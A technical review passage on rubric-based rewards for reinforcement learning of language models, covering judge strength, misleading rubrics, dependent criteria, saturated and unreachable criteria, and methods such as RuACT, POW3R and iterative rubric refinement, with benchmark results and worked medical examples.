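Gunjal and colleagues provide stronger evidence, in work that they posted in July 2025 and presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 20,000 science prompts. The runs differed in how the judge arrived at the reward:

- a mark from 1 to 10 with no rubric
- a mark from 1 to 10 after comparison with a reference answer
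- four general criteria for every prompt, such as being concise and free of errors, all with equal weight
- criteria for the specific prompt, combined by formula
- the same specific criteria, with the judge reading the whole list and giving one mark from 1 to 10

The fourth method uses hand-set weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. The fifth needs no numerical weights, because the judge determines how much each criterion matters.

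The fifth method did best overall. Compared with grading without a rubric, it improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. These are relative gains, so a 31% gain would raise a score of 20% to about 26%. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is harder to dismiss because those questions have an answer key, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's preferences. The method had only a small advantage over grading based on a reference answer. The four general criteria did worse than specific ones because they didn't cover what each prompt needed.

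A single overall mark did best, even though Pan and colleagues found separate verdicts more accurate. This may be because an overall mark can give partial credit and take account of how the criteria fit together. The confusingly worded negative criteria may also have made the formula perform worse.

The exact weights seem to matter less than having enough criteria. In another of Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on full rubrics scored 37.2% on HealthBench. Removing the importance labels raised this to 38.8%, and removing the negative criteria left it unchanged. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

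### Does a rubric make up for a weak judge?

Gunjal and colleagues also trained the same policy with four different judges. These are the trained policy's scores:

| Judge | Overall mark with rubric | Overall mark without rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 27.9% | 25.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen 14B | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 26.7% | 22.0% |

The smallest judge gained the most from rubrics, but the next smallest gained almost nothing, so these results alone don't show that rubrics help small judges more. A separate test gives better evidence that they do. Gunjal and colleagues took about 3,000 good medical answers, made a worse version of each, and checked how often judges scored the better one higher. Rubrics helped judges of every size do this more often, and small judges improved the most.

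*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found a similar pattern with newer models. With full grading instructions, the average marks were 0.864 and 0.873 from two cheap judges, and 0.845 and 0.867 from two frontier judges. Without the answer key, judges could still tell apart answers to a mathematics question that they could solve themselves. On questions that required the key, the spread of their marks shrank to about a third of what it was with the key, and judges that reasoned more came closer to the marks they had given with it.

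Rubrics don't always help weak judges, though. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges on the work of research agents and found that explicit rubrics helped only judges strong enough to apply them reliably. Those rubrics scored broad qualities such as relevance and factuality, so judges had to supply the knowledge needed to assess them.

The choice of judge still matters during training. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with five different judges, and the results varied substantially. Averaging the judges' scores did no better than using the best judge alone. Giving more weight to confident judges and leaving out rollouts on which the judges strongly disagreed did better than any single judge.

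### When the rubric misleads the judge

Following a rubric can lead a judge to the wrong verdict. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) had two small judges choose the better of two answers in cases where the worse one was more polished. For each pair, they sampled five rubrics from the model the judge was based on and had GPT-5 rate each rubric from 1 to 5. They then compared the judges' accuracy on 300 pairs that had at least one good rubric and one poor one.

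| Rubric given to the judge | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Rated 4 or 5 | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Rated 1 or 2 | 39.6% | 49.3% |

A poor rubric lowered accuracy by 11 to 12 points, so the judges got some pairs wrong that they would have got right without it. In the warfarin case, a criterion like "Gives her something effective for the pain today" could do this by favouring a reply that recommends ibuprofen. The size of the drop calls for some caution, because GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly on how well they distinguished the better answer from the worse one. A low rating could simply mean that the rubric favoured the worse answer.

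Kawabata and Sugawara trained the judge to reject misleading rubrics. For each pair of answers with a known winner, they sampled 16 rubrics and kept the one that pushed the judge furthest towards the right answer and the one that pushed it furthest towards the wrong answer. They used these to train one model to write helpful rubrics and another, the judge, to decide whether a rubric is helpful or misleading before judging the answers. If the judge calls the rubric misleading, it judges again without one.

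Across four benchmarks, this raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 74.7% to 78.5%, about what it reached with rubrics from a model four times its size. Tulu3-8B improved from 55.0% to 58.3%, far below the 70.4% it reached with the larger model's rubrics. Falling back on the judge's own opinion helps only if that opinion is sound. For example, a judge that doesn't know that warfarin and ibuprofen interact might well reject the criterion that would correct its mistake.

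### Criteria that depend on each other

The weighted sum treats every criterion as independent. In the sodium bicarbonate example, that let an overdose beat a safe dose by 13 points to 9. Instead of merging criteria, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, keep them separate but reduce the credit for a criterion when an answer fails another on which it depends. For a criterion with one prerequisite, the formula is

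$$q = p\,\bigl(q' + (1 - q')\lambda\bigr)$$

where $p$ is the judge's original score for the criterion, $q'$ is the score for its prerequisite and $\lambda$ is the share of credit that remains if the answer fails the prerequisite. Lv and colleagues set $\lambda$ at 0.6 for a weak dependence and 0.2 for a strong one. It is 0 when a criterion applies only if another holds, such as a penalty for a missing caveat that should count only if the answer gives medical advice.

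Suppose the points for the bicarbonate formula and for showing the steps depend strongly on recommending a safe dose. The overdose answer then keeps 1 of its 5 points for the formula and 0.6 of its 3 for the steps. Its total falls from 13 to 6.6, so the safe answer scores higher.

Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.6 on three benchmarks when trained with this method, compared with 66.4 when trained with the ordinary sum. Removing all credit whenever a prerequisite failed gave 64.0. Lv and colleagues attribute that low score to judges' mistakes, since one wrong verdict on a prerequisite can remove credit the answer deserved.

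### Scoring answers like an exam

Yazdani and colleagues replace the sum altogether. Their method, Rubric Response Theory, comes from educational testing, where a student's right and wrong answers serve as evidence of a single underlying ability. Here the student is a rollout, the questions are criteria, and the ability is the rollout's quality $z$. The chance that rollout $i$ meets criterion $j$ is

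$$P_{ij} = \Phi\bigl(a_j (z_i - b_j)\bigr)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The criterion's *difficulty*, $b_j$, is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of meeting it. Its *discrimination*, $a_j$, determines how sharply the chance rises with quality. If $a_j$ is 1, an answer one unit above the difficulty has an 84% chance and an answer one unit below has a 16% chance. If $a_j$ is 2, the chances are 98% and 2%, so the verdict says much more about which answer is better. For a negative criterion, avoiding the fault counts as meeting it.

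A small network predicts both numbers from the prompt and the wording of the criterion, and training updates it on new verdicts as the policy changes. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains all of a rollout's verdicts:

$$\hat z_i = \arg\max_z \left[\sum_j \ln P(v_{ij} \mid z) - \frac{z^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]$$

The last term expresses a starting assumption that most answers are close to average.

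Two replies with the same number of points can now get different rewards. Suppose one criterion requires a warning about bleeding and another requires a question about other medicines, with discrimination 1 for both and $\sigma = 1$. If an average reply has an even chance of giving the warning ($b = 0$) but rarely asks the question ($b = 2$), a reply that only asks gets 0.61 and one that only warns gets 0.43. If the warning is easy ($b = -2$) and the question has an even chance ($b = 0$), the order reverses, and the reply that only asks gets −0.61 while the one that only warns gets −0.43. Passing a hard criterion or failing an easy one is surprising, so it moves the estimate more. If the more common logistic curve replaced the bell curve, difficulty would not affect the order of the replies.

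The method doesn't use the points the rubric's author assigned, so a minor criterion can outweigh the bleeding warning just because few replies meet it.

That risk didn't show up in the average results. Averaged over four datasets, Qwen3.5-4B scored 1.7 points higher when trained with this method than with ordinary GRPO, whether Yazdani and colleagues weighted criteria equally or by their assigned points. On medical and science prompts, the gain was 2.8 to 5.6 points for hard and very hard criteria. But two other models showed almost no overall change (−0.2 and +0.1 points), and each result comes from a single training run. On outside benchmarks, the medical and science policies gained only 0.1 to 0.7 points.

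The method may be more useful for saving money. The judge learns most about an answer from a criterion that the answer has an even chance of meeting, and very little from one it is almost certain to meet or fail. Yazdani and colleagues had the judge start with the criterion expected to be most informative about the group, then updated the estimates of quality and used them to choose the next criterion. Using half the criteria, they came within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with full grading. Ordinary GRPO lost 2.3 points when it used a random half. On medical and science prompts, the selective method cut judging time by about half and the time for a whole training step by about a quarter, compared with using every criterion, but it also lost most of the method's advantage over ordinary GRPO.

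This method assumes that one underlying quality makes an answer more likely to meet every criterion, and that the verdicts are otherwise unrelated. Overlapping criteria violate the second assumption, because the method then counts one sentence in the answer as two pieces of evidence. Yazdani and colleagues found that estimated quality explained 73% to 85% of the relationship between verdicts, and that the rest was concentrated in criteria with similar wording.

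Rubrics with explicit trade-offs violate the first assumption. If a rubric asks for a reply of under 80 words that also includes two signs of internal bleeding, a safer option and a question about other medicines, a longer reply is more likely to include all three but less likely to meet the word limit. A single scale of quality can't describe both brevity and completeness, and Yazdani and colleagues suggest estimating several qualities for such rubrics.

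## When criteria no longer separate the answers

When the reward is a weighted sum, GRPO can learn from a criterion only if some rollouts in the group meet it and others don't. A criterion that every rollout meets is *saturated*, and one that no rollout meets is *unreachable*. Neither kind affects the update, even if it is the most important item in the rubric.

### Why the weight makes no difference

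Let $w_j$ be the weight of criterion $j$, $v_{ij}$ the verdict on rollout $i$ (1 or 0), $p_j$ the share of the group that meets the criterion, and $Z$ the total positive weight. Then the gap between a rollout's reward and the group's mean is

$$R_i - \bar R = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_j w_j\,(v_{ij} - p_j)$$

Every verdict and $p_j$ equal 1 for a saturated criterion and 0 for an unreachable one, so in both cases the bracket is zero for every rollout, whatever the criterion's weight. The weight also affects $Z$, but dividing by the standard deviation cancels $Z$.

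Take a group of replies to the warfarin question:

| Criterion | Weight | Replies that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| States that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding | 5 | all |
| Names at least two signs of internal bleeding | 3 | none |
| Asks what other medicines she takes | 2 | half |

Replies that ask about other medicines get (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7, and the rest get 0.5. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the advantages are +1 and −1. If the developer doubles the first weight to 10, the rewards become 12/15 and 10/15, or 0.80 and 0.67. The mean is now 0.73, the standard deviation is 0.067, and the advantages are still +1 and −1.

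In recipes that skip the division, such as Kimi K2's, doubling the weight shrinks the advantages from ±0.1 to ±0.067, so the policy is a third slower to learn to ask about other medicines.

### One small criterion can steer the whole update

The question about other medicines is worth only 2 points out of 10, yet it decides which replies this group reinforces. When a single criterion varies and a share $p$ of the rollouts meet it, the advantages are

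$$+\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} \quad\text{and}\quad -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

for the rollouts that meet it and those that don't. The weight doesn't appear in either expression, so a criterion worth a tenth of a point would push the policy just as hard.

The problem is worse when the difference between replies comes from a judge's mistake. Suppose eight replies deserve identical verdicts and the judge wrongly fails one of them on one criterion. That reply gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each. Such mistakes may not be rare. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a training judge that agreed with a much stronger judge on 91.4% of verdicts. If its errors were random and all 16 replies in a group deserved to pass a criterion, it would pass all of them only about 24% of the time. Errors probably cluster on ambiguous criteria, which would make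 that figure higher, but some criteria that appear to separate the replies are saturated criteria on which the judge made a mistake.

*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that inconsistent judging can reverse the sign of an advantage, so that training discourages a better-than-average reply. In a group of eight, if the standard deviation of the judging noise is twice that of the replies' true quality, a reply whose true quality is one standard deviation above the mean will get a positive advantage only about 70% of the time.

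It is less clear how much harm this does in practice. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trained models to recommend items, with rewards based on how many people had named each item. Dividing by the standard deviation could give an item named by one person in 40 the same advantage as an item named by all 40. The paper treats this 40-fold amplification as a worst case. One training run diverged after about 850 steps. But another model trained normally once the method controlled for length, and dividing by the standard deviation improved its results.

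*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares two variants of GRPO. Like Kimi K2's recipe, Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a minor criterion has only a small effect on training. DAPO leaves out groups whose rewards have a standard deviation of zero. This wouldn't help with the warfarin group, because its rewards differ.

### How common this is

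In *RuACT* (2026), researchers at Zhejiang University and Huawei trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions for 200 steps and recorded how many of the eight rollouts for each question met each criterion. In 25.19% of the 122,768 observations, no rollout met the criterion (unreachable), and in 35.69% all eight did (saturated). On average, a question had nine or ten criteria, and fewer than four of them could affect the update. The combined share of unreachable and saturated criteria stayed near 60% throughout training, and three quarters of the rollout groups contained both kinds.

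Tyagi and colleagues found slightly lower figures for two models they hadn't yet trained. On HealthBench and a set of questions about images, 17% to 26% of criteria were saturated and 20% to 33% were unreachable. The weights people had assigned to the criteria did not predict which ones would be useful, and about half of the highest-weight criteria gave no signal.

Sometimes every rollout in a group gets the same total, and the whole group is wasted. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) found that this almost always happened because every rollout met all the criteria, rather than failing them all. More criteria also saturate as the policy improves. In *RARE*, a growing share of the original criteria had given all eight video scripts full credit at least once, and that share grew faster late in training.

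### Missing behaviour and missing distinctions

Although saturated and unreachable criteria both cancel, they need different remedies. The RuACT researchers showed this with an untrained copy of Qwen3-4B.

With 64 extra attempts, the model met only 21% of the criteria that its first eight answers had all failed. Adding an unreachable criterion to the prompt raised the share of answers that met it from 1.13% to 91.25% across 100 such criteria, while generic instructions raised it only to 3.38%. So the model could meet these criteria but almost never did unless the prompt stated them.

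The 91.25% probably overstates what the model could do without seeing the criteria, because a good criterion often contains the answer. For criteria about facts, the test partly measures copying, since a model that has just read "States that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding" only has to repeat it.

For saturated criteria, the answers already show the required behaviour, but the rubric is too coarse to distinguish good versions from better ones. A separate judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how well it met the requirement, without seeing the original verdicts. Its scores differed within the group for 71% of saturated criteria, compared with 29% of unreachable ones. Any difference counted, so some of the 71% may be due to inconsistent judging.

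### Changing the weights

The remedy that takes the least extra work is to move weight towards criteria that currently separate the rollouts. Tyagi and colleagues' method, POW3R, does this after each pass through the training data. For each criterion, it measures how much the verdicts varied across rollouts and compares this with the average for the criterion's category, such as completeness or truthfulness. Criteria with more variation get a larger multiplier and the rest get a smaller one, always between 0.67 and 1.5. Each update applies only a fifth of the calculated change.

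The derivation above implies that lowering the weight of a saturated criterion should have no effect by itself. It has an effect in POW3R because each category gets a fixed share of the reward. The weight taken from a saturated criterion goes to other criteria in its category, which then count for more relative to criteria in other categories.

Across six pairings of a model with a dataset, POW3R scored 2.2 points higher on average than the ordinary weighted sum. Giving every category an equal share alone produced 1.0 of those points, so the adaptive weights added about 1.2. The policy also learned faster with adaptive weights in the one pairing for which Tyagi and colleagues give details, reaching a validation score of 46% by step 83, compared with step 249 for the ordinary sum.

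Other methods favour criteria that few rollouts meet. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Focal Reward* that easy criteria such as fluency saturate first, while the ordinary sum keeps rewarding them. Their method estimates how fully the best rollouts satisfy each criterion and gives less weight to those that are more fully satisfied. It beat the strongest fixed-weight method by 1.38 to 2.50 points on average, depending on the model. *CompoWorld* (2026), on training agents to work across services such as email and databases, sets each criterion's weight to a small constant plus the share of rollouts that fail it.

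Favouring rare successes can make training more sensitive to noise. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) notes that when success is rare, the update depends on the one or two rollouts that happened to succeed, which is when the signal is noisiest. If the single pass on a hard criterion was the judge's mistake, a larger weight gives that mistake more influence on the update.

None of these methods can help with a criterion that no rollout meets, as *CompoWorld* acknowledges. In RuACT's experiments, a simplified version of POW3R raised Qwen3-4B's average over four tests from 56.52 to 57.28.

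### Teaching what no rollout does

For an unreachable criterion, the policy needs an example of the missing behaviour. RuACT obtains one from the policy itself through *distillation*, which trains one model to match the probabilities that another assigns to each next token. Here the teacher is a frozen copy of the policy that has the missing criteria in its prompt:

1. Choose up to three unreachable criteria with the largest weights and add them to the prompt as instructions.
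2. Have the frozen copy write one reply to the longer prompt. Go on only if this reply earns a higher reward than every ordinary rollout.
3. Put that reply aside and take the best ordinary rollout. At each token, compute the teacher's probabilities for the next token with the extra instructions, and the policy's probabilities without them.
4. Adjust the policy to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

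If the teacher gives token $t$ probability $q(t)$ and the policy gives it $p(t)$, step 4 reduces

$$\sum_t q(t)\,\ln\frac{q(t)}{p(t)}$$

which is zero when the two agree. Suppose the best reply to the warfarin question has just finished a paragraph on pain relief. Having read the instruction to name signs of internal bleeding, the teacher might give a 60% probability to a word that would begin such a sentence. The policy might give that word 5%. Training raises the 5%, and after enough such corrections the policy may begin to list the signs without an instruction.

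Training directly on the teacher's reply would be simpler, but the policy would then learn from text written with instructions it won't have when deployed. *CriPO* (2026), which RuACT builds on, avoids this mismatch in the same way, by using the teacher only to correct the policy's own text. It also trains mainly with GRPO, because distillation alone can be unreliable.

The check in step 2 matters because instructions about one criterion can make the rest of a reply worse. Only 44.86% of the teacher's replies passed it. When the researchers removed the check from a version that used only the teaching, the HealthBench score fell from 38.57 to 37.45, though the score on questions like those in training didn't change.

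### Splitting what every rollout does

When a criterion is saturated, RuACT has a second model propose up to five narrower ones, based on the question and the original criterion but not on the rollouts. The judge then grades the group of rollouts on each proposed criterion. RuACT keeps only criteria that some rollouts meet and others fail, up to a maximum of three.

The original criterion keeps half its weight, and the new criteria divide the other half equally. Suppose RuACT splits the 5-point bleeding criterion and keeps two new ones, "Mentions stomach bleeding" and "Explains that even a few days of ibuprofen carry a risk". The original is now worth 2.5 points and each new criterion 1.25. Before the split, a reply that asks about other medicines but meets neither new criterion earned 0.7, and one that meets both but doesn't ask earned 0.5. They now earn 0.45 and 0.50, so their order has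 reversed. Bleeding still counts for no more than the 5 points the criterion's author intended, but it can affect the update again.

Of 93,523 proposed criteria, 64% got the same verdict on all eight answers to a question, so they couldn't separate the answers. The others aren't necessarily good, because the judge can be inconsistent. In an example from the paper, the question is which muscles are involved in breathing out, and all eight answers met a criterion about the abdominal muscles. RuACT split it into three criteria about particular muscles, which two, four and four of the answers met. On the criterion about the transversus abdominis, the judge passed one answer and failed another, although both state that this muscle "contracts to increase abdominal pressure". At least part of the new contrast is therefore noise.

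A test on 300 new groups of answers measured how often the rewards agreed with a separate judge about which of two answers was better. Agreement was 57.74% with the original criteria and 60.77% with the split ones. But separating more answers can also make a reward worse. When the researchers shuffled the new criteria so that they no longer matched the original criteria they came from, the rewards separated even more pairs of answers, but agreement fell to 53.62%.

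### What the two remedies gained

Qwen3-4B averaged 59.12 on the four medical and scientific tests when trained with both remedies, compared with 56.52 when trained with ordinary GRPO. It averaged 57.59 with teaching alone and 57.34 with splitting alone. The gain was 4.6 points on the research questions in ResearchQA, but only 0.5 on science questions like those in training. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B improved from 45.04 to 47.17.

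The researchers also followed 931 criteria that had been unreachable at the start. After ordinary GRPO, at least one of eight rollouts met 35.02% of them, because the policy had improved generally even though these criteria initially gave no signal. Teaching raised this share to 38.78%, and both remedies together raised it to 42.86%, which left more than half still unreachable.

A much simpler method came close to RuACT on the two medical tests. DAPO-style resampling, which discards groups whose rewards are all equal, averaged 47.78, compared with 48.23 for RuACT and 45.59 for ordinary GRPO. Every result comes from a single training run, so the 0.45 difference between RuACT and resampling may be due to chance. Both RuACT and resampling need extra computation.

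Language models also did all the judging. A second judge gave similar results (55.95 for GRPO and 58.62 for RuACT), so the gain is less likely to reflect one model's biases. But RuACT's answers grew longer than GRPO's during training, and both judges could favor longer answers. Both can also miss errors that the rubric doesn't cover. One question describes a man with a severe build-up of ammonia and far too much orotic acid in his urine, and asks how his disease is inherited. RuACT's answer met all ten criteria and earned a perfect score, even though it recommends giving him orotic acid.

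### Watching the pass rates

A developer who grades criteria separately already has the verdicts needed to spot these problems. A simple routine would be:

1. For every group, record how many rollouts meet each criterion. For a negative criterion, count avoiding the fault as meeting it.
2. Wait for several groups before calling a criterion saturated or unreachable. A policy that meets a criterion 95% of the time will produce eight passes out of eight in about two groups out of three. If prompts rarely come round again, pool criteria of the same kind, as *MetaRubric* (2026) does because the failures on any single criterion are too sparse.
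3. Test the judge on a saturated criterion by deleting the relevant sentence from a few answers. If they still pass, fix the wording before splitting anything.
4. Put an unreachable criterion into the prompt. If the policy now meets it, teaching may help. If not, the prompt may lack a fact that the answer needs, or the criterion may be faulty.
5. Look for groups in which one minor criterion produces all the variation, and read some of the answers it favours.
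6. Keep grading saturated criteria, at least on a sample of groups.

The last step guards against the model losing behaviour it has learned. While every rollout meets a criterion, the reward does nothing to maintain that behaviour, and updates from other prompts can weaken it. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, observed this with whole problems. They trained a model on reasoning questions about images and retested it on problems it had solved in every attempt. In 269 of 1,275 such checks (21%), some attempts now failed. A few of these problems may never have been fully mastered, since the earlier successes could have been partly luck. But in a controlled comparison, the longer they waited before returning to a problem, the further the model's performance on it fell behind that of a model that had reviewed it immediately.

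When a model starts failing some attempts at a problem it had mastered, the mixed results also restore the training signal that corrects those failures. Qin and colleagues used about 2% of their training prompts to review mastered problems, and the average score on eight benchmarks rose from 60.25 to 64.06.

The same reasoning applies to a single criterion, although they didn't study rubrics. Suppose that for weeks all eight replies to the warfarin question have warned about bleeding, and then one leaves the warning out. If the criterion is still in the rubric and the replies are otherwise equal, that reply gets an advantage of −2.65. If the developer has deleted the criterion, leaving out the warning doesn't lower its advantage.

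Reweighting can weaken this protection without removing the criterion. Huang and colleagues' formula would multiply a criterion's weight by roughly 1/64 if seven of eight replies meet it, and by 1/4 if half of them do. If the replies also differed on other criteria, a missing warning would hardly affect the score. POW3R never cuts a weight by more than a third, and RuACT leaves half of the weight on the original criterion.

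## Telling excellent answers from good ones

As a policy improves, its answers meet more of the rubric, but it still has to learn the difference between a good answer and an excellent one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that scoring mistakes do the most damage when they blur that difference. They also tested a way to write rubrics that distinguish between strong answers.

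### Why mistakes at the top cost most

When training includes a penalty for drifting away from the original policy, its ideal result has a known formula. If the original policy writes answer $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y)$ and the answer earns reward $r(y)$, the ideal trained policy writes it with probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The smaller $\beta$ is, the more the policy concentrates on the answers with the highest rewards.

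Zhang and colleagues assume that the true quality of the original policy's answers is uniform between 0 and 1, so that a tenth of them lie between 0.9 and 1. They also assume that the reward is a reordering of true quality. It can rank answers wrongly, but it has the same uniform distribution. The average true quality after training is then

$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,w(u)\,du, \qquad \text{with weight} \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

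where $q(u)$ is the true quality of the answers that earn reward $u$. This is a weighted average, and the weight grows exponentially with the reward. At $\beta = 0.2$, the tenth of answers with the highest rewards carries

$$\frac{e^{5}-e^{4.5}}{e^{5}-1} = \frac{148.4-90.0}{147.4} \approx 39.6\%$$

of the weight. The bottom tenth carries 0.65/147.4, or about 0.4%. Ranking the top tenth in reverse order therefore costs 90 times as much quality as ranking the bottom tenth in reverse order.

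How much quality that is depends on how hard the developer pushes the policy towards high rewards. The average starts at 0.5, and the formula gives these values after training:

| Mistake in the reward | $\beta = 0.2$ | $\beta = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Bottom half in reverse order | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Top tenth in reverse order | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Top half in reverse order | 0.63 | 0.52 |

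At $\beta = 0.2$, reversing the order of the top tenth of answers hardly matters, because those answers are nearly equally good. It matters more when the policy concentrates on the highest rewards. With the top half reversed, as $\beta$ shrinks, quality peaks at about 0.63 and then falls back towards 0.5, even though the average reward keeps rising. Reversing the bottom half does almost no harm.

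The assumption of uniform quality is less restrictive than it looks, because quality is uniform by definition if we measure it by an answer's percentile among the original policy's answers. With this measure, the formula gives the trained policy's win rate against the original.

The assumption about the reward is harder to meet, because rubrics produce ties. Suppose a rubric gives full marks to the best fifth of answers. A strongly trained policy will then choose among those answers at random, so their average quality will be 0.9. If the rubric ranked them in reverse order, the average would fall towards 0.8. Ranking the top answers wrongly is therefore worse than leaving them tied, which only prevents further improvement.

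The theorem also assumes that answers of equal quality earn equal rewards. A judge that scores long answers higher may give a weak but long answer a top score, so a rubric still has to keep weak answers out of the top. The top-scoring answers matter less when $\beta$ is large. At $\beta = 1$, the top tenth carries only 15% of the weight and the bottom tenth 6%. These exact percentages don't apply to a real training run, because GRPO also rescales the rewards within each group and developers usually stop training long before the policy reaches the ideal solution.

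### Rewriting a rubric from pairs of strong answers

The original policy rarely writes excellent answers, so there are few to learn from. Stronger models write them readily, but a reward model trained on their answers may learn to reward the wrong features. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs of the policy's own answers to health questions. The policy trained with that reward model won 26.8% of comparisons against a stronger model and scored 30.4% on HealthBench. When they added an equal number of pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the win rate rose to 30.7%, but the HealthBench score barely changed, at 30.3%. They concluded that the extra answers had mostly taught the reward model superficial features that appeal to a model judge.

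A rubric can in principle avoid this, because each criterion names one thing to look for and ignores the rest of the answer. Their method works like this:

1. A model writes a first rubric from the prompt alone.
2. The developer collects answers to the same prompt from strong models.
3. A judge scores all of them with the current rubric, and the two with the highest scores go forward.
4. The rubric-writing model reads both answers, works out what separates them, and adds, splits, rewrites or deletes criteria to capture the difference.
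5. The judge scores all the answers again with the new rubric, and the process repeats with the new top two.

One prompt describes a girl with repeated pain at the inner corner of her eye who now has chills and double vision. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro both correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes and called it an emergency. Both scored 18 out of 20 on the first rubric. The revised rubric gives 2 points for saying that urgent imaging is required and 1 for noting that other nerves may be affected. Only one answer earned these points, so the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27. The difference on imaging matters clinically, but the revision also added 3 points for avoiding a wrong main diagnosis, even though the rubric already gave 3 for the right one.

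### What the new criteria gained

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the revised rubrics and measured how often its answers beat those of Qwen3-8B, a finished version of the same model that reasons before it answers. In the table, "good" answers come from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The "diverse" pairs come from a pool of 16 answers per prompt by various leading models. PRBench is a benchmark of professional questions with expert-written rubrics.

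| Training | General win rate | Health win rate | HealthBench | Finance win rate | PRBench (finance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating great answers | 35.9% | 25.8% | 30.0% | 26.0% | 22.2% |
| Rubric from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 30.0% | 37.2% | 26.9% |
| Revised after one good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 29.1% | 39.1% | 26.9% |
| Revised after one great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 31.6% | 42.2% | 28.4% |
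| Revised after four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 33.5% | 48.9% | 29.6% |
| Revised after four diverse great pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 35.1% | 49.6% | 30.2% |

Revising the rubrics with great pairs of answers helped more than using good pairs, and four pairs helped more than one. The benefit of using diverse answers is less certain. Diversity added 3 points on health questions but only 1 on general prompts, where a win rate measured on 1,000 test prompts has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Imitation did better on general prompts than the rubrics revised after one good pair.

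GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates. Zhang and colleagues chose this so that disagreement between the rubric writer and the final judge wouldn't obscure the effect of the answer pairs. But a higher win rate may then partly mean that the rubrics captured GPT-4.1's preferences more fully. HealthBench and PRBench largely avoid this problem because human experts wrote their criteria, although a model still applies them. Scores rose by 5.1 points on HealthBench and 3.3 on PRBench. These gains are better evidence than the win rates, especially since the reward model trained on strong answers had improved its policy's win rate but not the policy's HealthBench score.

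The rubrics remained poor at ranking strong answers. On pairs written by Qwen3-8B, the original rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time. Agreement rose to 45.8% for rubrics revised after one great pair and 49.2% for those revised after four. On pairs from the weaker base model, agreement started at 66.2% and rose only to 68.9%. These figures count every tie as an error, so a score below 50% does not necessarily mean a rubric is worse than chance.

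### Making criteria harder on purpose

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, used a similar step to build a collection of about 110,000 prompts with rubrics. Several models first write criteria using a reference answer, and the method merges them. A model then reads two high-scoring answers and writes stricter criteria that the better one should pass and the other should fail. For example, "Is the code correct?" might lead to a criterion about handling an unusual input within a set running time. The method adds these to the earlier criteria. Even Qwen3-235B, a far larger model than the ones the researchers trained, averaged only about 0.6 on the finished rubrics.

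Qwen3-14B, trained with these rubrics, scored 69.3 on HealthBench, compared with 67.2 for OpenAI's GPT-5. It first learned to imitate GPT-5.1 answers that scored well on the rubrics, and was then trained by reinforcement learning on medical prompts. This didn't make it stronger than GPT-5 in general. The version trained for science scored 58.5 on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, compared with 85.7 for GPT-5.

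The stricter criteria account for only part of the result. In a separate comparison without the imitation stage, rubrics that a single model wrote directly gave a HealthBench score of 60.9. Adding reference answers and writing principles raised the score to 63.8, merging then raised it to 65.0, and the stricter criteria raised it to 66.2. The stricter criteria made more difference on LLMEval-Med, another medical benchmark, where they raised the score from 75.6 to 79.5.

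Li and colleagues also left out penalties because they found that judges apply negative criteria unreliably. Including penalties lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2. But without them, an otherwise excellent reply to a patient on warfarin would lose no points for recommending naproxen, which raises the risk of bleeding.

### Would a finer scale solve the problem?

Chen and colleagues argue in their survey that yes-or-no criteria separate poor answers from acceptable ones well, but are less able to separate good answers from excellent ones. In the Tournament-GRPO paper, Yang and colleagues cite insight, use of evidence and methodological rigour as examples of qualities that can lag behind.

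However, as with ArenaRL and QUEST, scores can bunch near the top on finer scales too. *Before the Action* (2026) describes a benchmark in which language models propose hypotheses and judges score them from 1 to 5. In scientific fields, 95% to 98% of the scores were 4 or higher. Direct comparisons still separated the models, but also changed their ranking, which doesn't show which ranking was right.

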